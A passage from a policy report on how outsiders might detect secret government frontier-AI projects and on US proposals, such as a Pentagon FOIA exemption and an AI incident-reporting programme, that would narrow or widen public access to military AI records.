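| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Close to none |

The 10-megawatt threshold is based on one small study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

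A project to train a frontier model from scratch would be well above that range. The leading data centres had about 100,000 H100s in mid-2024, and Epoch AI expected the largest in 2026 to have the equivalent of 1.4 million. It found that such sites take 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, so outsiders would have some warning.

Early research needs far less computing hardware than building a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new algorithms in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need a much bigger site to build a frontier model.

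### Power, permits, chips and staff

A large project would leave other traces, but few would identify it as a state AI project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips would need about 130 megawatts of power. A utility would notice a new customer of that size, but the customer could be a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 megawatts. A government could also avoid the public grid by generating its own power. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power on the scale that 100,000 chips would need.

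Building permits and land records are useful mainly for commercial sites. Permits often include the number of generators or the date of each phase. A government that builds on a military base may need no local permit and would not have to buy land, though satellites would still pick up the construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that no single public database covers the locations of data centres, so outsiders have no complete list to compare a new site with.

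Chip orders may be the most useful records, because so few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. In principle, that would still be enough for a site almost as large as the biggest commercial ones. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't establish where the chip is.

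Governments with access to private sales records could learn more than public records show. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a joint US–Chinese system of chip controls. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be a lot of computing power. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* gives the group's median estimate for a secret Chinese project as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about the size of the largest data centre forecast for 2026. One of the plan's authors replied that this figure did not yet allow for the chance of detection. The group says it is very uncertain about these numbers. Outsiders who rely on public records alone would do worse than the plan's inspectors.

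Hiring is another possible sign. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI. If a government recruited several hundred of them, their colleagues would probably notice, and someone might talk, as Google's employees did about Maven. But hiring is likely to become a weaker sign as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people.

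Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from these signs. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a project that spread its training over many small sites would be highly unlikely to stay secret if investigators combined several methods. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, assumes an international agreement with enforcement powers that a journalist with a satellite subscription doesn't have.

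*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more cautious about sites with strong security and warns that underwater data centres would be hard to find. That may be a minor problem for now, because it is unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale needed to train frontier models (Teague, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026).

A government that wanted to hide a large project would probably do better to use a known site than to build a secret one. Suppose analysts would notice an unlisted gigawatt site 95 per cent of the time. If they initially put the chance that one existed at 10 per cent, finding none would lower it to about half of 1 per cent. But that search wouldn't rule out a government project at a site they already knew about. Epoch AI admits that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave it "in the dark about who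 uses it", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a secure national project would need a new data centre designed for security from the start. If that is right, a government that worried most about foreign spies would also leave the most visible evidence, because it would have to build a new site. A government in a hurry might accept the risk of spying and take over part of a commercial site instead.

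### Buying access to a model

A government can use a frontier model without training one. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power. By comparison, the Pentagon's first commitment to OpenAI was just under $2 million. If the supplier runs the model in its own data centre, the buyer needs no land, power connection or chips, and its use is mixed with other customers' use. The only official traces may be a line in a database and a contract file, which a government can withhold much more easily than it can hide a data centre.

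A military needs some hardware to run a model on its own classified network, but much less than it would need to train one. No satellite could pick out a cluster as small as the 16 H100s that a PLA laboratory requested. Outsiders know about that request only because the laboratory advertised it.

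## Proposals to widen or narrow public access

When a government buys access to a frontier model, the contract file may be the only official record of the purchase, so the rules for releasing such files strongly affect what the public can learn. In June 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for a new power to withhold unclassified records. Other proposals would make more records public, or would let more people see secret material without publishing it.

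### The Pentagon's proposed exemption

The proposal, dated 25 June, would add a section 130f to title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. It concerns controlled unclassified information (CUI), a label that does not by itself exempt a record from FOIA. Under the draft text, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, the defence secretary could withhold information after determining in writing that it meets three conditions:

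1. Officials have properly designated it as CUI.
2. It needs protection and would reveal vulnerabilities in defence operations or programmes that, if exploited, would probably lead to significant disruption or damage.
3. The public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the harm to the Pentagon.

The defense secretary could apply the controlled unclassified information (CUI) and national security labels directly, even to a document still being drafted. A state or local government that held a copy could not release it under its own law. The Pentagon would have to explain each decision in writing to anyone who asked.

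In its analysis, the Pentagon says that other statutes already protect some kinds of controlled unclassified information, and that a single rule would be simpler and make decisions more consistent. It says the aim is to keep information about vulnerabilities from potential adversaries, but gives no example of a harmful release.

More than 40 signatories objected on 31 July in *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department's proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026). They included the ACLU, EPIC and The Intercept, three organisations that have sued for AI records. They argued that the Pentagon can already classify anything that would endanger national defence, and that other exemptions protect sensitive unclassified material. Controlled unclassified information includes safety reports on military housing and reviews of contractors' performance. The signatories called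 the promised explanations "illusory", because a requester would have to file a second request to learn why the first had failed. According to EPIC (2026), the coalition wrote to four congressional committees. It wants the two that normally handle FOIA, House Oversight and Senate Judiciary, to consider any change.

The Reporters Committee argues that the secretary could satisfy all three conditions just by asserting that they are met. This is slightly overstated, since the text describes a particular kind of harm and a judge could ask whether a record fits the description. But judges already defer heavily to officials on national security, and would probably be even less willing to overturn the secretary's view of the public interest. The Reporters Committee's comparison of the proposal with classification is stronger because, unlike the classification rules, the draft does not prohibit officials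 from withholding records to hide embarrassments or provide for their eventual release.

The new section would follow section 130e, the critical-infrastructure statute that the Pentagon used to withhold its Maven files. It would remove The Intercept's objection that the older statute was mainly about physical hazards. A report that Lantern, the hypothetical drone-video software, misses vehicles in fog would fit the new test well, but a contract clause on what the Army may use Lantern for would not, because it reveals no weakness an enemy could exploit. Given how it handled the Maven files, the Pentagon could plausibly withhold both.

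### Earlier versions and the 2027 defence bill

The Pentagon has asked for similar powers many times. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* that a FOIA exemption the Pentagon had used to protect operational information covered only personnel matters. Congress responded with the critical-infrastructure statute, but the Pentagon wanted broader protection and by 2021 had asked for it seven years in a row, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon renews effort to withhold more unclassified records*. Most versions failed in committee. The Senate Armed Services Committee accepted one in 2016, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it from the final bill.

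The 2021 version would have protected military tactics and rules of engagement. Pentagon lawyers promised not to apply it broadly enough to cover acquisitions or the oversight of contractors, as Roll Call reported. The 2026 proposal comes with no such promise. It covers only vulnerabilities, whereas the 2021 version also mentioned the "capabilities" of critical infrastructure, but for AI contracts the missing promise probably matters more than this narrowing.

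The Pentagon hoped to get its exemption through the annual defence bill, but its proposal came after the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and its House counterpart had both left committee on 15 June. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, so the close vote is weak evidence of House members' views on FOIA. According to POGO, the Senate failed to bring its own version to the floor, so negotiators had to work from the House bill and the Senate committee's text.

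A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Whether it includes section 130f is unconfirmed. Even if it does, the exemption would have no legal force until both chambers passed the bill and the president signed it.

### Fuller spending records

Congress has already adopted one reform that widens public access, the Stop Secret Spending Act, which extends USAspending.gov to other transaction agreements (OTAs). The Treasury has until 2029 to automate the data transfer, so the benefit will come slowly.

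POGO, a watchdog group, wants Congress to restrict OTAs and collect data about them. It argues that "the jury is still out" on whether they produce better results than ordinary contracts, and it backed five sections of the fiscal 2026 defence bills that would limit their use or require data collection. The Pentagon says OTAs attract new suppliers because they involve less paperwork. That is a reason to be careful about limits, but a weak reason to oppose reporting, because the agency reports the award, not the supplier.

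Subaward reporting is harder to improve, because the main contractor has to do it. Stricter enforcement would burden the companies that OTAs are meant to attract, but it would also reveal more about AI than any other change to the spending data. Google worked on Maven under a subaward, and most of what Poulson later learned about the project came from subaward descriptions. A simpler fix would be to add a field naming the developer of any AI model in the product. This would identify the company behind a reseller such as Carahsoft or Thundercat without requiring anyone to report every lower-tier payment.

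### A register of defence AI

A public register would extend the civilian AI inventories to the Pentagon, with sensitive details in a classified annex. The AI commission that EPIC sued recommended in its 2021 final report that the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI assess the risks of AI systems that affect Americans and tell the public more about their use of AI.

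The public part of Lantern's entry might give its purpose, supplier, stage of development and responsible office, and state whether anyone independent had tested it. The annex would list the aircraft, where the Army flies them and the detection rates. Congress would receive both parts. The White House divided its 2024 memorandum on national security AI in much the same way.

The Pentagon could start from the classified list of AI activities it showed the GAO, but Congress or the White House would have to make it publish a version. The register would mainly reveal systems that outsiders had never heard of. Officials would still decide what belonged in the annex, and a cautious official could put nearly everything there. Publishing the number of withheld entries would at least let readers judge how incomplete the list was. They could not do this with the 2024 inventory, which left out almost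 half of ICE's tools.

### Publishing what contracts allow

Other critics, such as Senator Warren and the former Justice Department lawyer Alan Rozenshtein, are more interested in the terms on which the Pentagon uses AI systems than in a list of those systems.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies make a similar case about the secret framework for reviewing frontier models. They argue that rules known only to the largest developers disadvantage smaller and open-source ones and may help the largest entrench themselves. They also point out that Congress is trying to write laws on the same subject without having seen the framework.

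The Pentagon could publish the clauses of its AI contracts on permitted uses, safeguards, testing and human control, without the descriptions of what the company must deliver. No law requires this. A supplier might object under FOIA's Exemption 4, but that covers only commercial information the government obtains from outside. It applies much better to a supplier's prices or technical methods than to a restriction the two sides negotiated. FOIA also requires an agency to post a record online once it has released the record and three people have requested it.

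Routinely publishing signed contracts would have shown whether OpenAI's "minimal refusal rates" clause was ever in force, but not how often the models refused requests.

### Faster answers, possibly with AI

In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon would have had to close about 10 per cent more FOIA requests than it did just to keep up with new ones, let alone reduce its backlog. More staff would help, but agencies have been losing staff, and some officials now hope AI can do part of the work.

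In an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, FOIA lawyer Adam Marshall takes seriously the hope that AI could help agencies answer records requests. The annual number of requests has risen by a million in a decade, and the number of government records is also growing quickly. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests. Several agencies, including Homeland Security and the National Archives, have tried AI for FOIA work. Marshall can imagine software that handles a whole request, interpreting it, finding the records, redacting them and writing the reply.

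Marshall doubts that agencies should want that. He proposes judging each task by how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. By that test, software can safely acknowledge requests, tell people where they are in the queue and remove duplicate documents. Decisions at the core of FOIA carry much more risk. He also wants agencies to measure whether a tool gets more releasable information to the public, and sooner. A subcommittee of the federal FOIA advisory committee asked the Justice Department for guidance on AI in 2024, but the department had issued none by September 2026. The White House budget office does not list FOIA processing among the uses of AI that it presumes to be high-impact, which Marshall calls a mistake.

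Redaction is difficult to automate. Software might miss a classified sentence, whose release can't be undone, or black out a harmless one, leaving the requester with only a black bar and an exemption number. Officials are more likely to get into trouble for the first mistake, so an agency would be tempted to set the software to withhold any doubtful text. A person could check the results, but checking every line would use up much of the time saved.

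Removing duplicates could help a requester get an answer much sooner when the set is as large as the 5,000 Maven pages, which may well include many copies of the same emails. But a faster answer is of little use to the requester if an exemption covers everything.

### Protecting auditors and acting on their advice

Auditors such as inspectors general can see records that FOIA requesters can't, so some reformers would rather strengthen these auditors than rewrite FOIA's exemptions. In June 2021 the House passed a bill that would have let a president remove an inspector general only for specified causes, such as neglect of duty. The law Congress passed in 2022 requires only that the president give notice and reasons, and it did not prevent the dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025.

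Congress could return to the stronger version, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Protecting an inspector general's work, rather than the inspector general, would be legally safer. For example, Congress could require an inspector general to audit the Pentagon's largest AI programmes every two years and publish an unclassified summary. A new inspector general would inherit the duty, and a missing audit would be obvious.

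POGO has also urged Congress to act on GAO recommendations that the Pentagon has left open for years, especially on shipbuilding. The December text of the defence bill, for example, includes a section on carrying out the GAO's recommendations about technical data for the F-35 fighter. Congress could likewise set a legal deadline for the Pentagon's overdue guidance on buying AI.

### Reporting AI failures inside the Pentagon

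An AI incident reporting programme proposed by a House Armed Services subcommittee could produce some of the missing evidence on how military AI performs, at least inside the Pentagon. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as the first federal programme to track AI incidents comprehensively.

The subcommittee published its draft on 27 May 2026 for inclusion in the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The programme would cover exploitable weaknesses and incidents, including any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, works outside its approved limits or performs materially worse than before. An official chosen by the defence secretary would collect the reports, look for recurring problems and track the fixes. Soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level could make protected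 reports.

Suppose an engineer at a subcontractor noticed that an update had made Lantern worse at telling ambulances from army trucks. At present the engineer might tell a manager, who might not tell the Army. Under the proposal the engineer could report it directly, and the Army could check whether other programmes used the same model.

Wiley Rein points out that the draft promises only that a person who reports in good faith will not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". An agency that wanted to drop a troublesome supplier could find another reason. The firm also warns that the draft does not define "harm", and that developers may hesitate to share unfinished models if every flaw is reportable. Clearer thresholds would address most of that worry.

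As the firm describes it, the programme would share its lessons within the Pentagon but not publish them. It would still create reports that do not exist now, which auditors could read and requesters could ask for by name. Aviation offers a model for publishing such reports. For decades, NASA has collected pilots' confidential reports of safety problems and published them with the names removed.

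Section 130f would work against this. A file of AI weaknesses is almost exactly the kind of information that "would reveal vulnerabilities" in defence programmes. If Congress enacted both proposals, the Pentagon would gain its best records of AI failures and a new legal ground for withholding them from the public. Both proposals depend on what the final defence bill contains.

The December text includes two sections on testing. One concerns the availability of annual reports from the Pentagon's operational testing office, which describe how major weapons have performed in realistic tests. The other would create a "test and evaluation repository". The House Armed Services Committee described an earlier version of it as a central record of test facilities and other assets, so it may not hold test results.

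### Checks behind closed doors

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer, argues that publishing more documents would not be enough. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she writes that secrecy already hides national security decisions from the public, and that AI makes them harder to understand even for the officials involved, who may be unable to explain a model's output. An agency could release every contract and still not know why its software had flagged a particular person.

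Deeks therefore looks for ways to hold agencies to the law when the public cannot watch. Her main proposal is a statute for high-risk uses of AI, modelled on the law that requires the president to approve each covert action in writing and the government to inform the intelligence committees in Congress. A similar rule for AI might require high-level approval, a legal review and notice to Congress before an agency used a system to choose targets with little human involvement. She also expects technology companies and foreign allies to restrain agencies to some extent, because they often know about secret programmes and can refuse to take part. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an example of a company trying to impose such restraint and of the consequences it can face.

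Congress has adopted narrower reporting requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 130f of title 10, which the Pentagon's proposal would renumber, requires written notice within 48 hours of certain sensitive military operations. Neither requirement would have given Warren the terms of the AI contracts.

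Notifying legislators does little good if they cannot assess what they are told. In 2003, after a secret briefing on an NSA surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff. An AI system would be at least as hard to judge from a briefing.

Outside experts with security clearances could supply the missing knowledge. The AI commission recommended independent testing centres for national security AI that might affect Americans, and a stronger role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its Democratic members. JASON, a group of scientists who study secret technical problems for the government, has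 long advised the Pentagon, and the December bill would change its advisory role.

| Check | Who sees the evidence | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published records | Anyone | Whatever the agency releases | Almost nothing on performance |
| Notice to Congress | A few committees and their cleared staff | Usually nothing | Little time or technical help to assess it |
| Cleared reviewers | A small group of experts | A summary, if the agency approves one | The government controls their access |

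Unlike FOIA requesters, cleared reviewers could test the model itself. They could measure how often Lantern mistakes a tractor for a tank, and repeat the test after each update. But the public would have to trust reviewers whom the government had chosen and could shut out. Publishing contract terms would make it easier to check whether that trust was justified. If a published contract required an independent test before every update, a journalist or a member of Congress could ask, even without access to the result, whether the test had happened.

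### Do published records help rivals?

The main argument against more disclosure is that rivals read the same documents and can combine them. A supplier's name in one record and a sensor in another can together reveal something that neither does alone. The Pentagon made this argument about Maven, and Poulson's work and the American studies of PLA notices support it. Chinese analysts can presumably piece American records together in the same way.

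The argument has no clear limit, however, because almost any fact might be useful in combination with others. It is convincing only when an official explains what a rival could learn from a particular record that it could not already learn from public ones. Roll Call noted that in 2021 the Pentagon gave no example of harmful disclosures in the ten years since *Milner*. Officials might reply that giving an example would draw attention to the damage, but they could still describe one to Congress in private.

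The usual reply is that the government can release rules and contract terms without technical detail. The research on China supports this, because the most useful facts in the PLA's notices were supplier names, chip models and technical requirements. A Chinese rule on who must approve an AI-generated target would also have interested researchers, but it would have helped much less in stopping a purchase or defeating a weapon.

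Disclosing a contract's rules can sometimes help an enemy. If a contract required a human operator to confirm every strike, an enemy who read it would know that jamming the operator's connection might prevent a strike. But the Pentagon has published its directive on autonomous weapons, so it evidently considers some such rules safe to release. OpenAI has also published excerpts from its contract. Releasing the official text of those clauses would give a rival little further advantage and would let Americans check whether the excerpts were complete.

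The objection is strongest against the register and fuller subaward data. A register would give a foreign intelligence service a list it would otherwise have to assemble, and a small subcontractor named in public may be easier to hack than the Pentagon. Officials could reduce the risk by grouping sensitive systems into broad categories or by naming some suppliers a year or two late. Test results are harder to separate into public and secret parts, because an error rate that would help the public judge whether a targeting system is safe could also help an enemy fool it. It would be better to give that evidence to cleared reviewers than to publish it.
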